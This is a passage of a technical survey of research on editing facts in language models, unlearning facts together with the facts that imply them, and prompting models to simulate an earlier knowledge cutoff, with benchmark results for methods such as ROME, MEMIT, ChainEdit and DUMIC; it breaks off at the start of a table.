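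Cohen and colleagues counted an edit only if the model gave the new fact when asked directly, and they counted a test question only if the model could already recall the facts needed to answer it. A low score therefore can't result from a failed edit or from a connecting fact that the model never knew.

They tested the editors ROME, MEMIT and MEND. MEND trains a second network to turn ordinary fine-tuning updates into local ones. Average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%, depending on the model. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three kinds of fact.

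| Editor | Logical generalisation | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Scores for subject aliasing were much higher, at least 86.8% in every setting, so the models did connect the new fact with the subject's other names, but they mostly failed to draw conclusions from it. The low scores for relation specificity are an equally serious problem for the editing methods, because the models had recalled other facts about the subject that didn't depend on the edited one correctly before the edit, and got most of them wrong afterward.

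Models were especially poor at updating the consequences of an edited fact when it concerned a popular subject. ROME's accuracy on logical generalisation in GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that this is because edits to popular subjects are more severe. ROME's edits worked better in larger models.

Cohen and colleagues got their best results from a method they call in-context editing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The prompt begins "Imagine that", states the new fact and then asks the test question. This beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-weight model, and by 29 points on Meta's 7-billion-weight LLaMA. OpenAI's GPT-3, which the researchers could only test this way, averaged between 78% and 90% on the three kinds of fact. It was still weak at logical generalisation, scoring 31% for popular facts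 and 33% for recent ones, and it declined to answer 49 of a sample of 100 such questions. In-context editing can update a model's answers without deleting the old fact from its weights.

Newer editors still do poorly at updating the facts that follow from an edit. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) compared several methods on the same subjects from RippleEdits. On Qwen2.5-7B, retrieval, which looks up the relevant edit and adds it to the prompt, scored 0.438 out of 1. AlphaEdit scored 0.168, ROME 0.145 and WISE, which keeps edits in a side memory, 0.142. AlphaEdit's near-perfect scores on the standard tests are therefore weak evidence that its edits carry over to related facts.

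Comparisons between methods require some caution. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that RippleEdits scores cover only the edits that each method completed. In its own tests, the scores covered from 18 to 99 edits out of 100. A method that succeeds only with easy facts could score higher than one that also succeeds with hard ones.

### Multi-hop questions

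*MQuAKE* (2023) tests longer chains of facts. If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Each question in the benchmark combines two, three or four facts from Wikidata. A language model wrote three wordings of each question, and an edited model passes if it answers any of them correctly. One part, MQuAKE-CF, has more than 9,000 cases with invented changes, although most researchers use a subset of 3,000. The other, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 cases with real changes.

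After being edited with MEMIT, the model gave the new fact 96.2% of the time when asked for it directly, but its accuracy on multi-hop questions fell from 40.5% before the edits to 7.0% afterwards. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (2024) attributes such failures to editors changing shallow layers, while the later steps of multi-hop reasoning draw on deeper ones.

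*MQuAKE* also introduced MeLLo, a method that keeps the edits in an external list. The model splits a question into smaller ones, answers each in turn, and checks each answer against the most similar edit on the list. With GPT-3, this raised accuracy to 68.7% when the list held the edits for one case, but only to 41.2% when it held the edits for 3,000 cases.

The benchmark turned out to contain many errors. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, audited it and found several kinds:

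- **Edits that spoil other questions.** One case makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen, while another expects an answer based on Haasan's real citizenship. With 100 of the 3,000 cases edited, such conflicts affected 67% of all cases. The figure for MQuAKE-T was 76%.
- **Edited cases that conflict with each other.** With all 3,000 cases edited, 998 expected an answer that another edit had changed. For the Ford Mustang, one case names Nintendo as the manufacturer and two others name Fiat.
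- **Missing steps.** In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three wordings leave out part of the chain. One asks for the religion of Albert Mohler when the intended question is about the religion of Mohler's employer.

These errors don't overturn the main result. *MQuAKE* applied and tested one case at a time when comparing editors, so edits from other cases couldn't interfere. The missing steps could have affected the result, but they occurred in only 672 cases, or 22% of the total, which is too few to explain the whole 33.5-percentage-point fall in accuracy.

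The errors did distort the ranking of methods that handle many edits. Zhong and colleagues' own method, GWalk, stores edits as a graph and answers a question by following one relation at a time through it. With Vicuna-7B and 1,000 edited cases, GWalk's accuracy was 36% on the original questions and 57% on the corrected ones, while MeLLo's stayed between 14% and 15%. The audit also questioned some reported gains. PokeMQA, for example, trained parts of its system on cases outside the 3,000-case subset and then reported results on that subset, although both sets of cases use the same 37 relations.

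### Working out the consequences for the model

If editing a fact doesn't also update its consequences, a program can work out what else should change and edit that too. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) does this with logical rules.

1. Find candidate rules. The program searches Wikidata for different paths between the same pairs of things. People are often citizens of the country where they were born, so a person's birthplace followed by that city's country becomes a rule for nationality. This produced 3,120 candidates.
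2. Keep the rules that the model accepts. The program puts each rule into words and asks the model how generally it holds. About 180 rules remained.
3. Apply them to the edit. If an edit makes Carol the father of Alice, a rule gives Alice's mother as Carol's spouse. The program asks the model for Carol's spouse and, if the answer is Mary, adds the fact that Alice's mother is Mary.
4. Write the original fact and the derived ones into the weights together, using an existing editor.

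With MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, this raised logical generalisation on RippleEdits' popular facts from 18.6% to 58.7%. The share of original edits that succeeded fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT works less well when several edits share a subject. MEMIT-Merge, a modified version, avoided most of that loss and raised logical generalisation to 61.5%.

Dong and colleagues then removed questions that required a connecting fact the model didn't know. Logical generalisation with MEMIT-Merge rose to 71.0% with the rules but stayed at 19.5% without them, so missing knowledge didn't explain the poor results of edits without rules. In another test, they put the connecting fact in the prompt. Without any rules, this raised accuracy on the two compositionality criteria from 33.2% to 68.4%, but raised logical generalisation only from 19.3% to 33.1%. The edited model could often combine the new fact with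 another fact in the prompt, but it was much worse at recognising that a rule applied.

ChainEdit is the best evidence that weights can hold a changed fact together with its logical consequences. It doesn't show that a model will update those consequences on its own, because a program uses rules to list them and an editing method writes each one into the weights as a separate fact. Any consequence that the rules don't cover stays as it was, and Dong and colleagues warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the rule set expands. The rules and the test questions both come from Wikidata, and the researchers mined rules for the relations that RippleEdits uses.

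Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RIPPLECOT*, use five worked examples in the prompt to show the model how to reason from a new fact, without changing its weights. Each example gives a new fact, a question, the intermediate steps and an answer. On MQuAKE-CF, Vicuna-7B scored 87.3% with these examples, compared with 20.6% for the plain "Imagine that" prompt and 20.0% when that prompt also asked it to think step by step. The examples made less difference for stronger models. GPT-4o scored 79.1% with the step-by-step instruction and 87.9% with the examples.

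The worked examples came from MQuAKE, which may have given the method an advantage. When GPT-4o wrote the examples instead, without seeing any from the benchmark, GPT-J's score fell from 81.7% to 72.7%, still far above its scores with the weight editors. On RippleEdits, GPT-J scored 47.5% with the method, slightly less than the 50.2% it reached with MEMIT.

### What rational revision would require

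In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase and colleagues connect this view to belief revision, the philosophical study of how a rational agent should respond to new information. In the classical theory, named AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, an agent restores consistency by giving up the beliefs that explain and inform the least. AGM treats belief as all or nothing, so Hase and colleagues use Bayesian theory as their standard instead. A Bayesian agent assigns each belief a probability and updates the probabilities together as evidence arrives.

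Neither theory supplies a single list of consequences for every edit. If we learn that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, they might both be American, both be Canadian or both come from a third country. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possibility most similar to the actual world, but it is often unclear which possibility that is. If the edit is stranger, such as that the moon is made of cheese, we can hardly begin to list the consequences. We would have to decide, for example, whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

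Edits to family facts can also have more than one valid consequence. Siblings usually share a father, so an edit that makes two people siblings could give either one the other's father. Dong and colleagues note that either update is valid but both can't be true together, and ChainEdit's rules record the two options separately. The Prince example in RippleEdits depends on a similar choice. Prince's mother is supposed to stay the same, which fits the usual rule that siblings share a mother only if Carminowe's mother changes.

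The right conclusion also depends on what the agent believed beforehand. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle in which a green apple counts as evidence that all ravens are black, because "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are still unseen. The apple settles the question if it is the last one, but hardly matters if there are billions more. Two rational agents can therefore learn the same thing and reach different conclusions. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing research that had checked a model's background beliefs before judging its answers.

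It's also uncertain whether a language model has a single set of beliefs to revise. It may imitate the many people who wrote its training text, in which case an edit doesn't specify whose belief is changing. It may be closer to a database, which isn't meant to be consistent. Even if a model does have beliefs, nothing in its training teaches it to revise them. Training text doesn't change while the model learns from it, so there is no obvious reason why a few extra training steps on a sentence about Beyoncé's new album would make the model revise related beliefs.

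To separate these questions from the performance of editors, Hase and colleagues built a small world in which the right answer is always known. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about 100,000 facts, based on Wikidata, and trained a transformer with 83 million weights on them. Some facts made others more likely. Where a person studied, for example, affected the person's probable occupation. A Bayesian model learned from the same sentences by counting:

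p(o | s, r) = (1 + n_o) / Σ(1 + n)

Here n_o is the number of sentences that give object o for subject s and relation r, and the sum covers all possible objects. An edit counts as additional sentences, either 1,000 of them or just enough to make the new fact at least 95% likely. For a fact that depends on another, such as an occupation, the Bayesian model averages over the possible values of the fact it depends on:

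p(job | s) = Σ p(job | school) · p(school | s)

The sum runs over all the schools person s might have attended. Suppose an edit makes it 95% likely that s attended a certain architecture school, where 80% of students become architects, compared with 2% of people elsewhere. The probability that s is an architect is then 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.02, or about 76%.

Hase and colleagues edited the transformer with a light form of fine-tuning and compared it with the Bayesian model on 5,000 cases. The transformer learned the edited facts almost perfectly, and facts about other subjects barely changed. But where the edit should have changed the most likely answer to a dependent question, the transformer's agreement with the Bayesian model fell from 97% before the edit to 1% after. One edit gave Grace Stone Coates a different place of study, which in this world made "politician" the most likely occupation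 instead of "Hollywood producer". The transformer learned the new place of study but did not update the occupation.

The transformer was very small and handled words such as "not" and "or" poorly even before editing, and the researchers tried only one editor. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Still, the training text and the edit determined exactly how probable each answer should be. The failure therefore can't be explained by test answers that don't strictly follow from the edit, as the failures on RippleEdits and MQuAKE might be.

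### Whether a model could be right to resist

Many benchmark edits describe things that could never happen. Suppose an edit moves the United Kingdom to Oceania. A model that still describes the country as close to France contradicts the edit, but it also keeps one of thousands of facts that are evidence against the edit. A person who heard such a claim would doubt the source before revising what they know about geography. Perhaps edited models fail to carry changes through to their consequences because so many of the changes are absurd.

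Results with real changes count strongly against absurdity as the main explanation. On MQuAKE-T, where every change actually happened, multi-hop accuracy fell from 34.3% to 0.3% after editing. RippleEdits allows a more direct comparison of true and false facts. With MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, accuracy on logical generalisation was 21.8% for recent facts, which are true, and 58.4% for false facts about random subjects. The two sets differ in other ways, including how well known the people and places in them are, but if absurdity were the main obstacle, accuracy should have been higher for the true facts.

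Edited models also don't behave as though they were resisting the edit. If they were, they would presumably repeat the old fact when asked about it directly, but they give the new one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failed answers for each of several combinations of model and editing method. After ROME edits, the model gave its original answer in only 20% to 27% of these cases. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a wrong or unrelated answer.

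The objection is stronger for edits made in the prompt. With in-context editing, 65% of GPT-NeoX's failures and 71% of LLaMA's were answers such as "unknown" or "a mystery". Such answers are sensible when a model is told to imagine something false and then asked about a detail that the false statement leaves open. Benchmark designers can reduce such conflicts by choosing plausible changes, as *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) does with invented future events.

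Hase and colleagues think we want two incompatible things from models. A developer correcting a model needs it to accept any edit, however surprising, while a public chatbot should doubt false claims from its users. Benchmarks can't distinguish the two situations because edits come without a source, and their scoring usually assumes that the model should comply. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) uses another language model to grade the answers to false edits, with instructions to fail any response that rejects the expected answer and gives a different one. A model that explained why the United Kingdom can't be in Oceania and answered "Europe" would therefore fail, as would one that ignored the edit.

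## The view that a fact is forgotten only when it can no longer be inferred

People who want a model to forget a fact usually worry that someone will recover it. Suppose a model has learned that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross, and a developer trains it to stop giving that answer. If the model still states that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone who asks for those two facts can deduce that Wyatt is her child. Wu and colleagues, who invented this family, argue that the model has not forgotten a fact until nobody can deduce it from what remains. Unlike tests of edits, which check a fact's consequences, this view concerns the other facts from which it can be deduced.

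### How unlearning makes an answer less likely

Unlike an external database, a model's weights have no rows that a developer can delete, so most unlearning methods train the model further until the unwanted answer becomes improbable.

The simplest, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. Training lowers the loss L = −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to the continuation y of a text x. Each step moves the weights θ a small distance in the direction that reduces L fastest. Gradient ascent moves them the other way, with η as the step size:

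θ ← θ + η∇L

This makes y less likely, but −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training therefore keeps lowering p long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which also damages the model's knowledge of other facts.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares the current model with the original one through the ratio r = p_θ(y | x) / p_original(y | x), and minimises

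L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β),

where σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. Differentiating gives

∇L_NPO = [2r^β / (1 + r^β)] ∇log p_θ(y | x).

At the start r = 1, so the factor in square brackets is 1 and the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, the factor shrinks slowly towards zero. With β = 0.1, the value that Wu and colleagues used, it is still 0.67 when the probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value, and 0.40 at a millionth.

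Wu and colleagues also tested two methods that first train a copy of the model on the unwanted fact until it overfits. Task vector subtracts a multiple of the resulting weight change from the original weights. Who's Harry Potter leaves the original weights unchanged and lowers the probability of words that the training made more likely in the copy. All four methods target only the unwanted fact, not the facts that support it.

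### Deductive closure and the minimal set

Wu and colleagues define deep unlearning with a set of facts K, which the model holds, and a set of rules R. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) is K together with everything that the rules yield when applied again and again until nothing new appears. If a method removes the facts U, it has deeply unlearned the target k when

k ∉ Ω(K ∖ U, R).

This is close to what belief revision calls contraction. A model that had forgotten everything would also satisfy it, so Wu and colleagues add the idea of a minimal deep unlearning set, U*. Removing all of U* puts the target out of reach, but removing only part of it does not. A target can have several such sets, and the two scores use whichever one the method came closest to removing:

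Recall = |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy = |(K ∖ U*) ∖ U| / |K ∖ U*|

Recall is the share of the minimal set that the method removed. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that it left in place.

The Flores–Ross family makes a small example. K contains three facts:

- T, the target: Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross.
- A: Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross.
- B: Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross.

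The only rule is that if X's husband is Z and Y's father is Z, then Y is X's child, though in real life this fails for stepchildren. To keep T from being recalled or inferred, a method has to remove T and one of the two facts that imply it, A or B, so the minimal sets to remove are {T, A} and {T, B}.

| Facts removed | Is T still available? | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | Yes, by deduction from A and B | 1/2 | 1 |
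| A | Yes, directly | 1/2 | 1 |
| T and A | No | 1 | 1 |
| T, A and B | No | 1 | 0 |

Forgetting only the target gives perfect accuracy and a recall of 0.5. Forgetting A and keeping the target gives the same scores, so recall measures how much of a minimal set the model has forgotten, not how well the target is hidden. Any set of removals that blocked every deduction of the target would contain a complete minimal set and give a recall of 1. At any lower recall, even 0.9, the rules can still produce the target, so the model has not deeply unlearned it.

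With hundreds of facts, finding the minimal set that best matches a method's removals is computationally hard. Wu and colleagues approximate it by building many sets at random. Their program lists every combination of facts that implies the target and picks one fact from each combination to remove. It repeats this for each fact it picked, since the rules could allow that fact to be inferred again too. It then restores facts one at a time wherever the target still can't be inferred. For more than half of the facts in their benchmark, this produced between 6 and 17 different minimal sets.

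### The 2024 results on invented families

That benchmark, EDU-RELAT, describes 100 fictitious people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs. Its 48 rules connect the family relationships. Wu and colleagues invented the people because real databases have too many gaps. For example, one might record that country A borders country B but not that B borders A. They fine-tuned four models on the invented facts, from Microsoft's 1.3-billion-weight Phi-1.5 to Llama 3 8B. They then tried to remove 55 family facts one at a time, using a fresh copy of the fine-tuned model for each.

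No method reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy in any model. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B came closest. Its average recall was 0.75 when the researchers required an accuracy of at least 0.8, and its average accuracy was 0.77 when they required a recall of at least 0.8. The benchmark has 700 facts, so an accuracy of 0.77 means losing about 160 unrelated facts to forget one. Even then, most of the targets could still have been deducible, because a recall of 0.8 leaves part of the minimal set in place.

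Removing only the target was much easier, and gradient ascent did it with little loss of accuracy. The difficulty therefore lies in removing the supporting facts, and a single target can require removing more than ten of them. The unintended losses were also mostly among facts of the same kind as the target. At the required recall, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts in the two Llama models but only about 60% of the other family facts.

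The results were around 0.1 better in the Llama models than in the smaller ones, and Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models better represent how facts are connected. However, these experiments date from 2024, and the largest model had 8 billion weights. The families are also simpler than most knowledge, since every rule is certain and the model was deliberately taught every fact. Later researchers relaxed both conditions.

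### Real facts and uncertain support

Most evidence for a fact is weaker than a family rule. Attending a company's board meetings and signing its decisions suggests that someone is its chief executive but doesn't prove it. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, therefore replaced the fixed rules with a judge. They used five unlearning methods to try to remove facts from Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The 200 facts, which each model already knew, came from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata.

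To find what might still support a target, they asked the model about chains of up to three facts leading from the target's subject to its object. For each fact, the model answered yes, no or unknown, and the researchers computed the entropy of its answer,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which is zero when the model is certain and about 1.58 when it gives all three answers the same probability. A fact counted as known if the model answered yes and H was at most 1. OpenAI's o4-mini then read the surviving facts and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target from them. The Unlearning Effectiveness Score is the average proportion by which this rating fell after unlearning. If the rating drops from 4 to 1, for example, the score is 0.75.

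One target fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, an office complex in Toronto. After unlearning, the entropy of the model's answer rose from 0.252 to 1.127, so by the direct test the fact was forgotten. But the model retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that Brookfield Office Properties owns Brookfield Place, and the judge inferred the target from these.

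That inference is a reasonable guess, but an architect can work for a property company without having designed every building it owns. Still, when three doctoral students rated 50 sets of facts on the same scale, their ratings correlated strongly with those of the judge, o4-mini. When they disagreed, the students had often missed paths in sets of 50 to 100 facts, or the judge had overlooked an inference with several steps.

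Counting supporting facts lowered the effectiveness score by at least 20% in most settings and by more than 30% in over half of them. These percentages often exaggerate the effect, because many methods had hardly worked to begin with. In one setting, the score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007. Where the direct test showed substantial forgetting (a score above 0.6), counting supporting facts lowered the score by 2% to 31%, and the smallest reductions mostly came from runs that had also badly damaged the model's knowledge of neighbouring facts. Among runs that left at least 80% of answers about neighbouring facts unchanged, the best score with supporting facts counted was 0.585, down from 0.690 on the direct test.

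Wei and colleagues also found that unlearning looked more successful when they counted only facts the model held with high confidence, because the judge no longer had the less certain facts that had helped it infer the target. Their "recall" is the share of supporting facts that survive unlearning, so lower is better, unlike recall in EDU-RELAT, where higher is better.

### Asking for the same fact in other ways

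A fact can also survive in forms that need little or no inference. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, tested 15 unlearning methods with questions that were rephrased, replaced the subject, reversed the relation, or needed one step of reasoning. The unlearned models still gave the forgotten answers to paraphrases, and their intermediate layers still held the target facts. The paper also introduces PerMU, a method designed to forget more broadly. It perturbs the model's probabilities to imitate an attempt to extract the fact, then lowers the probability of every word associated with the answer. In models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights, PerMU improved forgetting by up to 50.40% for the questions it trained on and up to 40.73% for related ones.

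In August 2026, Qian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), pointed out that earlier benchmarks with multi-hop questions had mostly used one kind, the chain. They built questions in six logical forms from the facts in MQuAKE and the Harry Potter novels. For a model that should have forgotten that the Tokyo Games took place in 2021, questions in these forms might look like this:

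| Form | Pattern | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism (the chain) | A → B, B → C, so A → C | Who was the US president in the year of the Tokyo Games? |
| Modus ponens | A → B, A, so B | Years that aren't multiples of four have 365 days. How long was the year of the Tokyo Games? |
| Leibniz's law | x = y, A(x), so A(y) | In which year did the Games of the XXXII Olympiad take place? |
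| Conjunctive composition | x in A and in B, so x in both | Which year had both the Tokyo Games and the delayed men's European football championship? |
| Disjunctive syllogism | A or B, not A, so B | The Games took place in 2020, 2021 or 2022, but not in 2020 or 2022. Which year was it? |
| Modus tollens | A → B, not B, so not A | Games that keep to the schedule fall in a multiple of four. Did the Tokyo Games keep to it? |

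Forget quality is the percentage by which accuracy falls after unlearning, relative to accuracy before it. It varied so much between question forms that no single form could represent the others. On Qwen3-14B, PALU, which concentrates on the first words of an answer, scored 80.4 on direct questions and −0.9 on modus tollens. Judged by direct questions alone, PALU had removed most of the knowledge, but the model still answered modus tollens questions about as well as before. On Llama 3.1 8B, the task-vector method scored 59.0 on direct questions, 63.5 on chains and 27.6 on modus tollens.

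For gradient ascent, NPO and task vector, disjunctive questions were among the hardest to suppress in all three models tested. Memory may not be the only reason, because a model can answer correctly without knowing when the Games took place if the question lists the options and rules out all but one, as in the Tokyo example. But other methods showed the opposite pattern, so the form of the question can't be the whole explanation.

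Indirect questions do not always reveal more remaining knowledge than direct ones. Gradient ascent on Llama 3.1 8B had a forgetting score of 72.0 on direct questions, but 82.8 on chains and 88.6 on modus tollens. A high score on indirect questions may reflect weaker reasoning, since a model that has become worse at reasoning will fail them even if it still holds the fact. PALU removed most of the MQuAKE knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B but also halved its score on a broad test of reasoning. Qian and colleagues found no method that removed knowledge thoroughly, resisted attempts to recover it, and left reasoning intact.

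### Cutting the paths that lead to a fact

All these studies diagnose the problem, and most of them apply unlearning methods that don't account for supporting facts. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues' *Making LLMs Truly Forget* proposed a way to choose which supporting facts to remove. The method, Deep Unlearning via Minimum Inferential Cuts (DUMIC), works with any existing unlearning algorithm. For the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings, it would go through three stages.

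1. **Search for supporting paths.** Starting from Ron, the program asks the model for related facts and notes every person or thing it mentions. It also inspects the model's intermediate layers for names that the model represents but doesn't write, using a decoding tool called the Jacobian lens. It then asks how each name is related to Ron and repeats the process from there, up to a set number of steps, keeping every path that reaches Ginny.
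2. **Check the paths.** A connection isn't necessarily evidence. Ron and Ginny attend the same school, but so do hundreds of unrelated pupils. Another language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads each path and decides whether its facts support the target. The program discards paths that don't, along with facts that the original model doesn't reliably know.
3. **Cut the cheapest set of facts.** The program gives each remaining fact t a cost c(t) equal to the model's confidence in it. It then looks for the set C that contains at least one fact from every path and has the lowest total cost, Σ c(t). The developer unlearns these facts together with the target.

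Suppose the model assigns 95% confidence to Arthur being Ron's father and 90% to his being Ginny's, and 85% to Molly being Ron's mother and 70% to her being Ginny's. Two paths connect the siblings, one through each parent, so blocking the inference means removing a fact from each. Removing the less certain fact from each path minimizes the total confidence removed, 0.90 + 0.70 = 1.60, and keeps the facts about who Ron's parents are. If two paths share a fact, removing that fact may break both.

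Using the hidden names in the search on Google's Gemma4-31B raised the number of valid paths from 828 to 1,376 and the share of targets with at least one such path from 76% to 93%. A search that used only the model's written answers would have missed many ways back to the target. The search still isn't exhaustive. A reference graph the researchers built from the seven Harry Potter novels contained 2,794 valid paths for the same targets, about twice as many.

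Wang and colleagues tested DUMIC on the 100 facts with the most supporting paths, and compared it with removing only the target and with removing every supporting fact they found. The table shows their results for Gemma4-31B with NPO-GDR, a version of NPO that also trains on facts the model should keep. Effectiveness refers to the supporting paths, and retention is the share of nearby facts on which the model's answer stayed the same.

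| What the method tries to remove | Facts in the set | Effectiveness | Retention of nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets only | 100 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Targets and the cheapest cut | 232 | 0.583 | 0.844 |
| Targets and all support found | 639 | 0.999 | 0.196 |

Removing all the support almost eliminates the paths, but the model then changes its answers on four out of five nearby facts. The cut achieves about a third of the gain in effectiveness with about a ninth of the loss in retention. The trade-off was better on Qwen3.5-27B, where the same algorithm's effectiveness was 0.555 for the targets alone, 0.883 with the cut and 0.947 with all the support removed. Retention was 0.948, 0.891 and 0.613, respectively.

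Some of the gain comes from training on more examples. When the researchers gave target-only unlearning on Qwen as many examples as DUMIC, its effectiveness rose from 0.555 to 0.716, about halfway to DUMIC's 0.883. The rest of the gain comes from choosing the right facts. With all five algorithms in this comparison, DUMIC's effectiveness was 0.033 to 0.167 higher and its retention was lower.

Effectiveness also fell as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, the average dropped from 0.991 with 50 targets to 0.915 with 100 and 0.729 with 200. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that doesn't need the original model for comparison, fell from 0.996 to 0.485. Wang and colleagues suggest that the search may have found a smaller share of the paths to the additional targets, and the cut can't break paths the search missed. A developer who has to honour thousands of deletion requests would be far beyond this range.

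### What the effectiveness score measures

DUMIC's effectiveness score has the same name as Wei and colleagues' but measures something else. No judge tries to infer the target. The researchers ask the unlearned model multiple-choice questions about the supporting facts and take its confidence in a path P to be its confidence in the weakest fact on it, C(P) = min C(t). If the model gets any fact on the path wrong or answers "unknown", the path scores 1. Otherwise it scores

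s(P) = 1 − C_after(P) / C_before(P),

and the overall score averages these values over the paths to each target and then over the targets.

This calculation does not include the target fact, so an effectiveness of 0.387 doesn't mean that the model infers the forgotten fact in the remaining 61% of cases, or in any of them. A model might correctly name the parents of Ron and Ginny and still fail to infer that the two are siblings, just as models edited with MEMIT gave the new fact almost every time but rarely used it to answer a multi-hop question. The score can also overstate forgetting, because a model might answer "unknown" to a question about Ginny's father and still use the fact in another context.

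How much this matters depends on the reason for forgetting. Wu and colleagues consider an adversary who extracts the supporting facts and does the deduction elsewhere. It then doesn't matter whether the model can combine the facts itself, and it is sensible to measure the model's confidence in them. If the model should instead answer as though it had never learned the target, researchers have to ask it questions whose answers depend on the target, as Qian and colleagues do.

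### The cost in innocent facts

Deep unlearning requires a model to forget facts that nobody objected to. Camila may want to keep her child's name private, but her marriage to Xavier could be public record, and so could Wyatt's relationship to Xavier. The model still has to forget one of them. With changed facts, the list of facts to forget can become very long. To prevent a model from inferring the year of the Tokyo Games, a developer would have to remove the date of the women's marathon, every report from the venues in the summer of 2021, and the fact that the 2024 Paris Games came three years after Tokyo's instead of four. Most of this information is true, harmless and useful.

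The natural reply is to remove a minimal set, with only enough supporting facts to break each path by which the target can be inferred. In the family of three facts, that means removing one supporting fact instead of two. On Gemma4-31B, DUMIC selected 132 supporting facts for 100 targets, compared with 539 when the researchers removed all the support they had found. If one accepts that the target must be forgotten, losing one or two more facts for each target may be tolerable.

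This reply limits what the developer asks the model to forget, but present methods also remove facts that nobody selected. The nearby facts in the DUMIC tests exclude the target and all the evidence for it, so the model should have kept its answers to every one of them. But retention fell to 0.844 with the cut, and it was only 0.926 when the training covered the targets alone. *DUSK* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning material that overlaps with material the model should keep, found the same lack of precision in nine recent methods. They often removed the surface text, but they either erased shared information or failed to forget the target fully. *The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues, 2026) found that the damage is worst for popular subjects, especially in larger models, while rare facts are much easier to remove without side effects. Removing an event as widely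 reported as the postponement of the Olympics would therefore probably do more damage than removing facts about a private individual who wants to be forgotten.

Some evidence remains whichever minimal set of facts is removed. In EDU-RELAT, children normally have their father's surname, so any question that names Wyatt Ross and Xavier Ross hints that they are related. Under a standard based on strict rules, this hint doesn't count, because a shared surname doesn't prove a relationship. Wei and colleagues do count weak evidence, which means a fact can always be inferred to some degree, so they define success as keeping its inferability below a chosen threshold, γ. A lower threshold requires removing more facts that were not themselves meant to be forgotten.

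Even after a threshold is set, someone has to decide which facts to give up. {T, A} and {T, B} are equally small, but forgetting who Wyatt's father is may matter much more or less to the people concerned than forgetting who Camila's husband is. DUMIC selects facts by the model's confidence in them, on the assumption that losing a fact the model barely knows matters less. But confidence is a poor measure of importance, and an obscure detail about a drug interaction could matter more than a famous actor's birthday. The minimum-cut calculation would work just as well if facts were weighted by importance, but someone would have to assign the weights.

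## The view that a model can be told to ignore what happened after a date

Editing and unlearning change a model's weights, and both tend to damage facts that were meant to stay the same. A simulated cutoff leaves the weights unchanged. A model told that its knowledge ends in 2018 still has everything it learned about the pandemic, but it should date the Tokyo Games to 2020, as was then planned. On this view, a model can keep later knowledge as long as that knowledge stays out of its answers. Zhang therefore describes temporal leakage as a problem of how a model uses knowledge, not of what it stores.

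### Why forecasters want simulated cutoffs

Anyone who can send a model a prompt can set a cutoff, even for models such as GPT-4o, whose weights OpenAI doesn't release. Changing the date only requires editing the prompt, so a researcher can ask one question as of 2018 and the next as of January 2021.

Other ways of testing a forecasting method are slow or limited. Researchers can ask about the real future, but they may wait years for the outcomes. They can use events from after the model's training ended, but Li and colleagues point out that there are fewest such events for the newest models, and that a fair comparison of several models needs events later than all of their cutoffs. Researchers can also train point-in-time models, but Qian and colleagues note that these are still small. If a prompt could make a model ignore what happened after a date, researchers could use any past election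 or share price as a test.

Early results were encouraging. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), researchers told models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter novels. On an existing unlearning test, GPT-4 with this prompt beat every Llama 2 model in the comparison, including those fine-tuned to forget the books. The researchers concluded that prompting becomes more effective as models get better at following instructions. But the prompt also lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

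### Three sets of questions with two answers each

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* tests simulated cutoffs with three sets of questions. Each question has an earlier answer, which is right at the cutoff, and a later answer, which is right for a model that uses all its knowledge. A cutoff of 2020 means the model's simulated knowledge ends on 31 December 2019.

| Set | Questions | Example (cutoff) | Later answer | Earlier answer |
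|---|---|---|---|---|
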